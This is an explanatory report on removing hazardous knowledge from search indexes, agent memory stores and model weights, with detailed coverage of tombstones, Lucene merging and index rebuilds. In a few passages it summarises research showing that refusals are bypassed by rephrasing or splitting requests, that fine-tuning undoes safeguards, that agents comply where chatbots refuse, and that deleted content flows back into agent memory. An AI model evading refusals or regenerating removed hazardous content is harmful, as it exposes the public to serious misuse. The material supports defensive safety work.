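# Deleting Hazardous Content from Search Indexes, AI Memory Stores and Model Weights

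## Where can an AI system hold hazardous knowledge, and what would removing it mean?

An AI system can hold knowledge in its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. It can also search outside collections of text while it works. Search engines have run such collections for decades, and their engineers have a settled routine for deleting documents. They usually mark a document as deleted immediately, remove its data later when they rewrite part of the index, and occasionally rebuild the whole index. Deletion from weights, called *unlearning*, is newer, and researchers still disagree about what should count as success.

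Deletion of either sort becomes a safety question when the material is *hazardous knowledge*, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The category is hard to define precisely. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a rule against help with bomb-making should cover only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Biology also has unclear cases, because some laboratory protocols are equally useful to honest biologists and attackers.

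Researchers can't safely publish a list of dangerous facts to check which ones a model knows, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests related knowledge instead. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Experts wrote the questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, and left out sensitive and export-controlled material. Each biology question has four answer choices, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%. A score near that level is indirect evidence that the model also lacks closely related dangerous knowledge.

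### Why refusal may not be enough

Developers usually guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, without removing its hazardous knowledge. Together with monitoring, this stops some people. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

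Users can still sometimes get around refusals and obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, as more than 100 independent experts found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems. They also credit developers with greatly raising the effort an attack takes, so refusal does provide some protection.

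The case for removal is stronger once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model, switch off the filters around it and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can often easily undo protections added after the main training run. Keeping hazardous text out of the training data is often much harder for an attacker to reverse, but even that did not necessarily last in the protein models the institute tested.

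Agents give further reasons not to rely on refusal alone. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools and stored notes. It will often comply with harmful requests that the same model would decline as a chatbot. Refusal is also only a behaviour of the model, so it doesn't protect a file of notes from someone who opens the file directly.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues instead for leaving the knowledge in the model. Its method trains a model both to refuse a question and to predict the hazardous answer to it under a special mark. The model is then much less likely to refuse harmless questions on related topics than one given ordinary refusal training, and its refusals are more precise the more of the hazardous domain it retains. This helps biologists with legitimate questions. The hazardous answers did not surface in normal use, but the knowledge stays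 in the weights, which is a risk if strangers can download and retrain them.

Developers combine several safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists five in current use: filtering of training data, post-training (further training after the main run), monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Data filtering and post-training act on the model itself. The list has no separate entry for cleaning the notes an agent keeps.

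### One question's path through an agent

Suppose an agent has 1,000 stored notes, and note 7 describes a dangerous procedure. The notes are the agent's *memory store*, a term for any external collection that an agent reads from, and often writes to, while it works. A user asks about the subject of note 7. The model turns the question into a query, which may be a few search terms or the question itself. The agent's software then passes the query to an index.

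An *inverted index* lists, for every term, the numbers of the documents containing it. The list for one term is its *postings list*. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 notes, the postings list for "temperature" is 7, 88, 212 and the one for "procedure" is 7, 212, 640. A search for both words compares the lists and finds notes 7 and 212 without opening the other 998. A scoring formula then ranks the matches. The most common one, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection and frequent in the note, and corrects for the note's length.

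A *vector index* finds notes that are similar in meaning to a query. A separate model converts every note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The software converts the query in the same way, and the index returns the nearest stored embeddings, perhaps the top five. A question can retrieve note 7 without sharing any words with it, so a keyword filter on questions would miss some that retrieve hazardous notes.

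*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes separate pieces of text in a vector index as the simplest and most widely used form of agent memory. These stores typically just accumulate text, or filter it very lightly. Many agents search both by keyword and by meaning. For example, the test environment in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a vector store for an agent's memories and a BM25 keyword index of 800 web pages.

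Next, the software copies the retrieved passages into the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers. The model can then draw on both these passages and the knowledge in its weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, calls knowledge in the weights parametric memory, and distinguishes it from the working memory of the prompt and from explicit external memory such as a vector database. Unlike working memory, which serves the current interaction, the weights and external stores persist.

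Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write the whole turn as two equations:

*a* = π(*u*, *W*, *R*(*M*, *u*))

*M*′ = WRITE(*M*, *W*, *u*, *a*)

Here *u* is the user's message, *W* the recent turns of the conversation, *M* the memory store, and *R* the retrieval step that picks entries from *M* relevant to *u*. The model, π, has fixed weights and produces the answer *a*. In the second equation, *M*′ is the memory store for the next turn, which may differ from *M* because the agent can write to the store after answering.

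The first equation shows why cleaning one place may achieve little. If the weights contain nothing about the procedure, note 7 can still supply it through *R*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text on dual-use biology. The models lacked the knowledge that the filter targeted, but they could use the relevant information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. Conversely, an agent without note 7 may answer from its weights. Lin and colleagues add that an agent with neither the note nor the knowledge may be able to use its tools to look up the procedure on the web.

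The second equation accounts for copies. After reading note 7, the agent might save a summary of its answer as note 1,001. Xie and colleagues point out that some memory systems keep the same information as raw conversation, extracted facts and compressed notes, and that deleting one leaves the others intact. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses the term *backflow* for a loop in which a model regenerates deleted content from its weights and the agent writes it back into memory.

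A search engine could apply three basic operations to note 7. A *tombstone* marks the note as deleted but leaves its data in place. *Compaction* rewrites part of the index without the marked notes. A *full rebuild* creates a new index from the other 999 notes and discards the old one.

### Four things that "removed" can mean

People who ask for note 7 to be "removed" may have any of the four aims below in mind. Whether a method has worked depends on which aim they have.

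| Aim | What must be true | For note 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The system no longer returns the item | No search brings up the note |
| Erasure | The item's data are gone from storage | No disk holds its text, index entries, embedding or copies |
| Incapacity | The system can no longer produce the knowledge | The agent cannot give the procedure from notes, tools or weights |
| Equivalence | The system is as if it had never held the item | The agent matches one that never had the note |

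The law sometimes requires only that information be hidden. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, discuss a 2019 ruling on Google by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court held that Google should act on people's requests by suppressing results in the versions of its search engine for EU member states. It did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage. Suppression is a sensible remedy when the harm comes from strangers searching for a person's name, but it is weaker for a dangerous procedure, because a single intruder who copies the disk would still obtain it.

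Erasure makes sense for a store, where each note has an address and an engineer can check whether its bytes are still there. It makes much less sense for weights. Bogen and colleagues explain that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one training example inside a model, since training turns the examples into parameters that people cannot easily interpret. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model. This works for a particular scientific paper but not for a general idea such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many documents that look harmless individually.

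Incapacity is the aim closest to what a safety team wants, and the hardest to test. Lin and colleagues define it by the most successful attempt to recover the target knowledge. They pair each way of running the agent that they evaluate with each questioning strategy that they permit, score how much of the knowledge is recovered on average under each pairing, and take the highest score. The agent passes if that score is below a small threshold and its usefulness on other questions has not dropped by more than a second threshold. Taking the maximum is right for hazards because an attacker needs only one route. But the definition covers only the routes the evaluators included, so an agent that passes may still reveal the knowledge through another.

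An agent's silence about an item is also poor evidence that the agent can't recall it. Xie and colleagues note that an agent would get a perfect score on a naive test if it had never stored the item, had wiped its entire memory, or refused every related question. They therefore give each memory system two versions of the same conversation, one with a request to forget and one without, and count an item as forgotten only if the system could recall it in the version without the request. Under this scoring, none of the systems they tested passed more than 1.5% of the requests.

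*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended to suppress it. Suppression can act on the model's input, internal states or output. Refusal is therefore also something like hiding, in the terms used here, because the model may still hold the hazardous knowledge in its weights.

Equivalence has the most exact definition. Yoon and colleagues state it for a training set *D* and a *forget set* *F*, the part of *D* whose influence should be removed. The rest of *D* is the *retain set*. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many slightly different models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on the retain set alone. It is approximate if the two probability distributions differ by no more than a chosen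 tolerance.

One common version of the tolerance is adapted from differential privacy. For every set of possible outcomes, the probability under unlearning may be at most *e*^ε times the probability under retraining, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

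Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this guarantee. By their standard, lowering a model's score on the WMDP questions is capability suppression, because the test doesn't involve a particular set of training data or a comparison with a retrained model. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make equivalence the better goal. Someone whose data a company used without consent has good reason to ask for equivalence. It is less useful to a developer worried about a pathogen, because a model that never saw a document may still be able to produce the information in it.

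Bogen and colleagues give a harmless example. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey, apparently because the licensed pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney parks. Similarly, if two of the other 999 notes together contained the procedure's main steps, an agent rebuilt without note 7 would be identical to one that had never held that note, but it could still give a user the procedure.

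## Why do search engines mark a document as deleted instead of erasing it?

An inverted index records a document in a separate postings list for each different word it contains. If note 7 contains 300 different words, the number 7 appears in 300 lists, and erasing the note means removing that number from all of them. Search engines mostly avoid this because they compress the lists and pack them tightly together, which makes an index small and fast to read but slow to change.

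### What removing one number does to a list

Suppose the word "filter" occurs in documents 3, 7, 12 and 20. An index usually stores the first number and then the *gaps* between neighbouring numbers, so the list becomes 3, 4, 5, 8. To read the list, the software adds each gap to the previous document number: 3 + 4 = 7, 7 + 5 = 12 and 12 + 8 = 20.

Storing the gaps between document numbers saves space because most gaps are small. The Stanford NLP Group's *Postings file compression*, part of an online textbook on search, uses a Reuters collection of 800,000 documents as its example. Each document number takes about 20 bits, and the lists hold 100 million of them, for a total of 250 megabytes. A word like "the" appears in almost every document, so nearly all its gaps are 1, which can be stored in fewer than 20 bits.

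To benefit from this, the index needs a code that stores small numbers in less space. The code in the Stanford NLP Group's *Variable byte codes* uses seven bits of each byte for the number and the eighth to show whether the number ends there. A gap of up to 127 fits in one byte, and larger gaps take two or more. This code shrinks the Reuters lists to 116 megabytes.

Removing document 7 from the list for "filter" also affects document 12, which the index recorded only as "5 more than the one before". If the software just dropped the 4, the list would decode as documents 3, 8, 16 instead of 3, 12, 20. It has to replace the 4 and the 5 with their sum, so that the stored list becomes 3, 9, 8.

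The new list is one byte shorter than the old one. Engines tend to store many lists end to end in one large file, because most file systems handle a separate file for every word poorly. Closing the one-byte gap would therefore shift every later list in the file, and the dictionary would then point to the wrong starting places. Some systems leave spare room after each list so that it can grow, which would confine the shifting to one list, but the software would still have to visit all 300 lists.

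The engine would also have to identify those 300 lists. An inverted index maps words to documents, so it offers no quick way to look up the words in note 7. Unless the engine has the original text or some other record of the note's words when it deletes the note, it has to search every list.

### Four hours against a fraction of a second

Updating documents one at a time can take up to one disk seek for each distinct word in a document, according to the Stanford NLP Group. A seek moves the disk's reading head to a new position, and the group's *Hardware basics* gives an average of 5 milliseconds for typical machines of 2007. At that speed, updating a document with 300 distinct words can take 1.5 seconds, and updating 10,000 such documents can take a little over four hours. The Reuters documents average only 125 distinct words, but updating 10,000 of them could still take about an hour and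 three-quarters.

Marking the same 10,000 documents as deleted means flipping 10,000 bits. This takes 0.1 milliseconds if each flip is one simple processor operation, using the textbook's figure of 0.01 microseconds per operation.

Erasing documents in a batch takes less work than erasing them one at a time, because documents share words. An engine with 10,000 documents to delete could visit each word's list once and remove all the unwanted document numbers together. But a batch that large would require rewriting much of the index, so the engine might as well do it in one sequential pass, which is called compaction. Compaction works best after many deletions have accumulated, so the engine needs a way to hide the documents in the meantime.

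For a long time, progress in hardware strengthened the case for waiting to erase documents. Büttcher (2007), in *Multi-User File System Search*, compared the disks in his experiments with those in a 1993 study. Sequential reading had become 50 times faster, but jumping to a random position only 2.5 times faster, so a seek took 20 times as long relative to sequential reading as it had before. He knew of no implementation of in-place updating that outperformed merging when adding new documents with a realistic amount of memory, even though in-place updating moved less data in theory. He cautioned that the result depended on the disk.

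Solid-state disks have no head to move. If one reaches a random position in a tenth of a millisecond, the four hours shrink to five minutes. That removes much of the original argument against erasing in place, but the data are still packed together. *KuroANN* (2026) describes a system that searches embeddings on solid-state disks and stores compressed codes in packed arrays, where an insertion in place would shift every later position. The system therefore marks deleted items with a tombstone bit and rewrites the arrays only in an occasional merge.

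Files in some formats cannot be changed in place. Parquet, a common format for large tables, compresses each column as a sequence, and its files are immutable. To remove a row permanently, a program has to write a new file.

Immediate deletion can be slow in ordinary databases too. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) cites earlier tests in which two popular databases, Redis and PostgreSQL, ran up to 20% slower when they had to delete data in real time. In the search engine Elasticsearch, every deletion command only marks data as deleted, which helps it avoid this slowdown but makes it hard to say when the data will be erased.

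### Keeping marked documents out of the results

The simplest scheme is the textbook's *invalidation bit vector*, a row of bits with one for each document. Deleting document 7 sets the seventh bit. The engine searches as usual, then drops any marked documents before returning the results. To change a document, it marks the old version as deleted and adds the new one as a separate document.

These marks take very little memory. Apache Lucene, the open-source library underneath Elasticsearch, divides an index into *segments*, which it writes once and afterwards only reads, merges or discards. Each segment with deletions has its own row of bits, one per document, so the row for 10 million documents takes about 1.25 megabytes. The developer salvatorecampagna pointed out that this is wasteful when almost no documents are deleted, and proposed storing only the numbers of the deleted documents when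 they make up 1% of the segment or less. With 0.1% deleted at random, memory use fell to about 0.16 megabytes. The proposal set a limit because the new form took slightly more memory than the old one with 5% deleted at random. Lucene now includes the new form, according to Apache Lucene's *Class SparseLiveDocs*.

When a search engine checks the marks affects both its scores and how much it has to store during a search. Chiueh and Huang's 1998 system, as Büttcher describes it, kept the numbers of deleted documents in a table in memory and checked the finished results against it. Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *Indexing Time vs. Query Time*, found two faults in this approach. The engine weighted the search words using counts that still included the deleted documents, so its scores were slightly wrong. It also had to keep the score of every document it examined. An engine looking for the best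 20 documents can normally discard any document that falls out of the top 20, but this one couldn't, because those 20 might all turn out to be deleted.

Their own solution used the file permissions in Wumpus, a search engine they had built for computers with several users. Wumpus keeps one index for everyone's files. When someone sends a query, it finds which stretches of the index belong to files that person may read, and cuts every postings list down to those stretches before scoring. To delete a file, Wumpus removes the file's stretch from its permission records, which amounts to marking the file as "cannot be read by anybody". The old postings stay on the disk, but the scoring code never receives them. The same method works for a file that has lost only its last few pages, because Wumpus records the position of every word.

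One of the two researchers counted more than 4,000 additions and deletions on his laptop in a typical working day, far more than the number of searches anyone would make, so deletions had to take little computation.

Filtering early also protects secrecy better. Büttcher warns that if an engine ranks documents by statistical relevance and removes forbidden ones only at the end, users may learn something about files they aren't allowed to read, because the scores of the files they can see depend on word counts that include the hidden ones. The same applies to deleted documents. For hazardous material this leak is small, since learning that some deleted notes used a certain word doesn't reveal the procedure in them.

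### Stale counts and ghost terms

Lucene combines features of both designs. It skips marked documents before the computationally intensive parts of matching and scoring, but leaves their contribution to the word counts in place until a merge. *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*, by Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, explains that updating the counts and the write-once files for every deletion would take far too much work. Marked documents also continue to take up disk space, some memory and document numbers, which are limited to about 2.1 billion per Lucene index.

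The stale counts affect ranking through *inverse document frequency*, the part of the BM25 formula that gives rare words more weight. A common version, which Struthers (2026), in *Dynamic Full-Text Indexing on Lakehouse Storage*, sets out, is

idf = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* the number that contain the word.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 notes, 10 of which contain a certain technical word, and the operator deletes eight of those 10 because they are hazardous. With stale counts, *N* is still 1,000 and *n* is still 10, so the word's weight is ln(1 + 990.5/10.5), or about 4.56. The correct values are 992 and 2, which give ln(1 + 990.5/2.5), or about 5.98. Until a merge, the weight is about 24% lower than it should be, so the two harmless notes that still contain the word may rank too low in a search for several words.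 When the merge finishes, the weight rises to 5.98 and the order of results can change, although nobody has edited a note.

Deletions spread evenly over the collection hardly change a word's weight. If the operator had deleted 500 of the 1,000 notes at random, including five of the 10 with the technical word, the correct weight would be about 4.51 and the stale one 4.56, a difference of 1%. Elastic calls the effect minor in practice unless the deleted documents differed statistically from the rest. Someone removing hazardous material picks documents by subject, so the deleted documents probably will differ.

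If the operator deletes all 10 notes, the word becomes what Elastic calls a *ghost term*. No live document contains it, but it stays in the dictionary with its postings list until a merge. An exact search for it finds nothing. A fuzzy search, which tolerates misspellings, can still match it, and the match can slightly change the results. Deleted documents also complicate spelling correction. One method suggests the similar word with the most hits, but the Stanford NLP Group notes that with an invalidation bit vector, the engine can no longer simply look up the correct number of hits. An engine that used the raw count could suggest a word that returns no results, and so reveal that the collection once contained it.

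An engine can mark documents and still keep exact counts. Struthers built a search index as a set of database tables on DuckLake, a system that stores tables in Parquet files and records deleted rows in separate *delete files*. When he deletes a document, his program

1. lists the distinct words in the document,
2. lowers the document count of each by one,
3. removes any word whose count has reached zero,
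4. deletes the document's postings, its recorded length and its text.

All of this happens in one transaction, so a search uses either the old state or the new one. As soon as the transaction commits, there are no ghost terms and the weights are correct. The old rows are still in the Parquet files, because every step only adds marks and new rows. But the program again has to do some work for every distinct word in the document, which flipping a single bit would avoid.

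### How much marked documents slow a search

The best-known measurement of how much marked documents slow Lucene down dates from before version 5.0, which came out in 2015. Lucene developer Michael McCandless compared two indexes built from the English Wikipedia, and Elastic published his results. Both indexes had 100 million live documents, but one also had 50 million documents marked as deleted. That index handled between 18% and 46% fewer queries per second, depending on the type of query.

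Numerical range searches lost the most, at 46%. Searches for word beginnings lost 41%, and searches for a single common word lost 31%. Some searches for words close to each other lost the least, at 18%. In those searches, most of the work is checking word positions, and Lucene discards the marked documents before that step.

With half as many marked documents as live ones, an engine that spent as long on each marked document as on each live one would do 1.5 times the work and so handle a third fewer queries per second. Elastic was reassured that the loss was usually well below 50%, the ratio of marked to live documents, but that comparison is too generous. Measured against a one-third loss, marked documents took almost as much time as live ones in searches for a common word, and skipping them early saved much time only in more elaborate searches.

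Büttcher found a milder slowdown in Wumpus. He took an index of 823 million postings and repeatedly deleted a random file and added it back, so the live data stayed the same while postings from deleted files accumulated. When the total number of postings had grown by 150%, the average query time had risen about 70%, from 340 to 580 milliseconds. The engine still had to read the deleted postings from disk, but it didn't use them in scoring.

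Struthers published a newer test in June 2026, in a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University. He indexed 457,685 web pages on a laptop, then alternated between running the same 100 queries and deleting another 10,000 rows. Query time rose linearly until about 60% of the index had been deleted. It peaked at around 65% and then fell, because having fewer live documents to score saved more time than reading the delete files added. By the time he had deleted 95%, the queries had taken about 2,350 seconds in total, compared with about 500 seconds when he rewrote the files after every 10% of deletions.

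That is a much larger penalty than Lucene's, but the two tests are hard to compare. DuckLake must read its delete files and match them against the original rows during each query, and hardly anyone deletes 95% of a search index. Struthers relies only on the trends, since he used one laptop and randomly generated queries.

None of these averages limits how slow a single search can become. *Residual-Entropy Accounting for Routed Atom-Budgeted Learned Indexes* (2026) proves a worst case for a family of *learned indexes*, which use a trained model to predict where an entry is stored. If half a million entries are inserted into one range and then all deleted with tombstones, a search that must return exactly the live entries in that range has to inspect all half a million tombstones, even if the range holds only 10 live entries. If the search skipped one, it couldn't tell whether that entry was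 live or deleted, so its answer could be wrong. The index can avoid this only by cleaning up or summarising the tombstones beforehand.

The proof doesn't cover inverted indexes, but marking every document on one subject as deleted can create much the same situation there. If a word occurred in 50,000 documents and the operator has marked them all as deleted, a search for that word may have to decode 50,000 postings and return nothing.

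## When does a marked document actually leave the index?

A marked document leaves the index when the engine next rewrites the segment that contains it. The timing usually depends on the number and size of the segments and the share of marked documents in them. It doesn't normally depend on how long ago a document was marked, so a deleted document may stay on disk for minutes or for years.

### What happens in a merge

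Lucene writes new documents into new segments. Every search has to look in all the segments, so Lucene periodically merges several into one, and marked documents disappear in the process. Suppose an agent's 1,000 notes are in segments of 400, 350 and 250, and the operator has marked note 7 as deleted. A merge then has four steps:

1. The *merge policy*, a set of rules for choosing segments, picks the ones to merge, here all three.
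2. The software copies the entries of the 999 unmarked notes into a new segment and renumbers the notes.
3. New searches switch to the new segment, while searches already under way finish on the old ones.
4. The software deletes the old files.

An operator can delay the last step without meaning to. Apache Solr is a search server built on Lucene, and its guide page *Index Segments and Merging* describes a setting that keeps earlier saved states of the index in case someone needs to go back to them. A saved state needs its old files, so note 7 stays on the disk as long as the state does.

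Some engines merge segments without removing deleted postings. Wumpus, which Büttcher and Clarke built, can join compressed postings lists by copying them unchanged. To remove deleted postings, it must decompress the lists, which slows the merge noticeably. Büttcher and Clarke therefore tested a version that removed them during a merge only if more than 20% of the postings involved belonged to deleted files. Otherwise, the merge would copy a deleted hazardous file's postings into the new index.

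### Why old documents can wait longest

The simplest way to add documents is to collect them in a small index in memory and merge it into one large index on disk whenever it fills up. If the collection has *T* postings and the small index holds *n*, this takes about *T*/*n* merges. Each merge reprocesses the whole index, so the total work grows in proportion to *T*²/*n*, according to lecture slides from Birkbeck. For the 100 million postings of the Reuters collection and a small index of one million, there are 100 merges. The first writes one million postings and the last writes 100 million, for a total of about five billion across all 100 merges.

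*Logarithmic merging* avoids most of this work. The engine keeps indexes of size *n*, 2*n*, 4*n* and so on, and merges two of the same size into one of the next size. According to the Stanford NLP Group, the engine processes each posting only once at each size, so the work grows in proportion to *T* log(*T*/*n*). In the Reuters example, it writes each posting at most seven times, for a total of no more than 700 million writes. It ends with three indexes on disk, with 64, 32 and 4 million postings, and every search has to use all three.

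Büttcher and Clarke timed both methods on 4.6 million medical records. With no searches running, logarithmic merging built the index in 21 minutes and simple merging in 57. They estimated that simple merging would be faster overall only with more than 24 searches per 1,000 added documents. Lucene's scheme was similar to logarithmic merging.

Logarithmic merging is faster than simple merging, but it can leave deleted documents on disk for much longer. Simple merging rewrites the entire index each time, so every merge can drop them. In the Reuters example, logarithmic merging creates the index of 64 million postings when the small index fills up for the 64th time, and leaves it unchanged until the 128th. The merged index then stays unchanged until the 256th. A hazardous document that goes unnoticed in the collection for years is probably in one of the large, old indexes that the engine rarely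 rewrites.

### How much deleted material engines tolerate

Merging to make room for new documents may not remove enough deleted ones, so engines also limit how much deleted material can build up. Wumpus tracks the share of postings that belong to deleted files. When this share passes a threshold, it removes those postings from the whole index and merges everything into a single index.

To choose the threshold, Büttcher and Clarke started with half a collection, added and removed documents at random, and ran 5,000 queries. They tried thresholds of 10%, 25% and 50%, with zero to 10,000 updates between queries. A threshold of 50% was a safe choice for most loads. On the medical records, 25% did better with fewer than about 5,000 updates per query. Also cleaning during ordinary merges reduced the total time only marginally.

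They were optimising total running time, which hardly depends on when any particular document is removed. In a store of 1,000 equally long notes with no additions, a 50% threshold would leave note 7 on disk until the operator had deleted about 500 notes. At five deletions a month, that would take more than eight years.

McCandless tested Lucene's rules under constant change in an experiment that Elastic published. He built an index of 100 million documents from the English Wikipedia, then kept replacing documents at random, so the number of live documents stayed the same. The number of marked documents rose to 45 million before a couple of large merges brought it down. After that, it moved between 35 and 60 million, or about 26% to 38% of all documents in the index, and dropped sharply whenever a merge finished.

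In Lucene, segments of the maximum size, 5 gigabytes by default, were not eligible for merging until half their content was deleted. If documents are replaced at random in an index of 100 million, it takes about 69 million replacements (100 million × ln 2) to delete half of a full segment, or about ten weeks at a million replacements a day. The first document deleted from the segment would remain in it for that long.

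McCandless considered random replacement a worst case because it spreads deletions evenly across segments. In real use, some segments collect deletions faster, and Lucene merges those sooner. His reasoning holds for the total amount of deleted data left in the index, but a single hazardous document could stay there longer than in his test. If almost nothing else in its segment is deleted, Lucene is unlikely to prioritize that segment for merging.

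Lucene has become stricter since then. By default, marked documents can now make up at most 20% of all documents in the index, live and marked, according to Apache Lucene's *Class TieredMergePolicy*. Every share McCandless saw after the first large merges was higher than this. In version 9.3, the default was 33% and the limit could be set anywhere from 20% to 50%. By version 9.5, the default had dropped to 20% and the minimum setting to 5%, and the minimum is now zero. The policy can also rewrite a single large segment that contains deletions, without merging it with others.

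Apache Solr still lists a default of 33% and a minimum of 20%, and describes the limit as a "best effort". An operator who cares about the figure should set it explicitly.

Neither default limits how long a marked document can stay in the index. One marked note among 1,000 is 0.1% of the index, far below the cap, so it can stay there indefinitely if no other change triggers a merge.

### Why not purge after every deletion?

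An operator can order a purge, which rewrites segments without waiting for the normal rules to select them. But rewriting a segment means copying its live documents. If deleted documents make up a share *p* of the segment's data, the engine writes (1 − *p*)/*p* bytes for every byte it frees. That is one byte when 50% of the data is deleted, nine at 10%, and 99 at 1%.

For this reason, the purge command in both Lucene and Solr by default skips any segment where 10% or less of the documents are marked as deleted. If note 7 is the only marked note in a segment of 400, it makes up 0.25% of the segment, so a default purge would leave it in the index, though the person who ordered the purge could reasonably assume it was gone. Setting the threshold to zero makes the command rewrite every segment that has a deletion.

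Keeping the whole index almost free of marked documents at all times is much more demanding. According to Apache Lucene, if marked documents are capped below 5%, the engine may merge nearly all segments continuously and immediately select the newly merged ones for another merge.

A forced merge could also keep documents deleted later in the index for longer. Apache Lucene's *Add a parameter to TieredMergePolicy to merge segments* records that, in older versions, a forced merge ignored the maximum segment size and could produce a single segment of, say, 100 gigabytes. Normal merging then skipped that segment until its live data had shrunk to about half the 5-gigabyte maximum, which meant losing 97.5% of its content. Since version 7.5, forced merges have kept to the maximum unless the operator asks for too few segments to hold the index at that size.

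Before version 5.0, an index that received only deletions never started a merge, because deletions, unlike additions, don't create new segments that eventually need merging. Its marked documents stayed until someone ordered a purge. Elastic called this a known issue and recommended periodic purges in the meantime. This matters for hazardous material because a closed archive receives only deletions while its owner cleans it up.

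Deletion takes much less work when all the documents in a segment are marked, because Lucene then drops the segment immediately, without merging it. Elastic suggests a separate index for each day or week when documents expire by age, since dropping a whole index is more efficient than removing some of its documents. An operator could also keep each batch of new, unchecked material in its own index, and drop that index without rewriting anything else if the batch turned out to be hazardous. This would not help with hazardous notes scattered among years of harmless ones.

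### Rebuilding from the source documents

A full rebuild creates a new index from the source documents, so the new index has no marks and its word counts are correct. The engine switches queries to it once it is ready.

Rebuilding the index in batches can be a good method if there are few changes, new documents can wait, and the machines have room for both the old and new indexes during the switch. Some large search engines also chose it to avoid the complexity of logarithmic merging, according to the Stanford NLP Group. *Incremental Text Indexing for Fast Disk-Based Search* (Margaritis and Anastasiadis, 2014) describes it as the traditional method for web search. The old index continues to answer searches during the rebuild because the new index's postings lists are still split between many partial files.

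Google worked this way until 2010. According to its post *Our new search index* (2010), the main layer of the index changed only every couple of weeks, and refreshing a layer meant analysing the entire web. *Large-scale Incremental Processing Using Distributed Transactions and Notifications*, by the engineers Peng and Dabek, describes how Google fetched several billion documents each day and ran them, together with the stored ones, through a series of 100 batch jobs. A document spent two to three days in this process before it could appear in a search.

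Google could not process new pages in isolation. A new page may link to old ones and affect how the index describes them, or it may duplicate an old page, in which case only one copy should appear. The batch jobs handled this by reprocessing everything.

Peng and Dabek's system, Percolator, looks up and changes only the affected entries. After the switch to Percolator, the median document moved through indexing more than 100 times faster, and the average age of documents in search results fell by nearly half. It used roughly twice the computing resources to handle the same number of fetched pages.

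A test on 240 machines also compared how quickly Percolator and the batch method found duplicates of new pages in a collection of a billion documents. When pages equal to 1% of the collection arrived each hour, the batch method took about 30 minutes on average to process a page, and Percolator took two seconds. At 40% an hour, Percolator could no longer keep up, while the batch method could handle more than 100%. The batch method reads data sequentially, which is much more efficient per byte, so a rebuild is the better choice when most of a collection has changed.

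Google's change made new pages searchable much sooner, but regular rebuilds have an advantage for erasure. If a new index replaces the old one every two weeks, a document removed from the sources will be gone from the index within about two weeks, plus the time the build takes. With incremental updating, the engine no longer discards the whole old index on a fixed date. Percolator stores its data in Bigtable, a Google database that keeps multiple timestamped versions of each value in read-only files and compacts those files later, so erasure again depends on compaction.

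### Why deleted pages come back

A rebuild removes a document from the index only if the document is gone from the sources. If an operator deletes note 7 from the index but leaves its source file in place, the next rebuild will read the file and index it again. Retraining a model on unchanged data has the same weakness. Web search engines constantly have this problem because most of their sources are on other people's computers.

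Google's tool for urgent removals lets website owners hide a page from search results for about six months, according to Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*. During that time, Google may still fetch the page and update its stored description. The page can reappear when the block ends. To make the removal permanent, the owner has to delete the page, put it behind a password, or add a tag that tells search engines not to index it.

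A block can also end early. If the page is unreachable when the owner uses the tool, Google assumes it is gone and lets the block expire. It treats anything that later appears at that address as a new page. The tool blocks only the address submitted, so the same text at a second address stays in the results until the owner sends another request.

Copyright removals last longer because Google keeps a *blocklist*, a record of what it must not return. It accepts copyright notices even for addresses not in its index, so that a page doesn't appear in results if Google fetches it later. Donaldson (2017), in *Beyond the DMCA*, an article about Google's handling of such notices, says that around 82% of the addresses approved for removal in one sample were not in the index. Google had nothing to delete for those pages, so the main effect of approval was to block them from future results.

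A blocklist for an agent's memory would need identifiers that survive a rebuild. Listing "note 7" would fail, because merges and rebuilds renumber documents and the same text might return as note 412. The source's address or filename works better, as long as nobody moves the file. A *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the text, would match an exact copy anywhere, but changing a single word would change the code.

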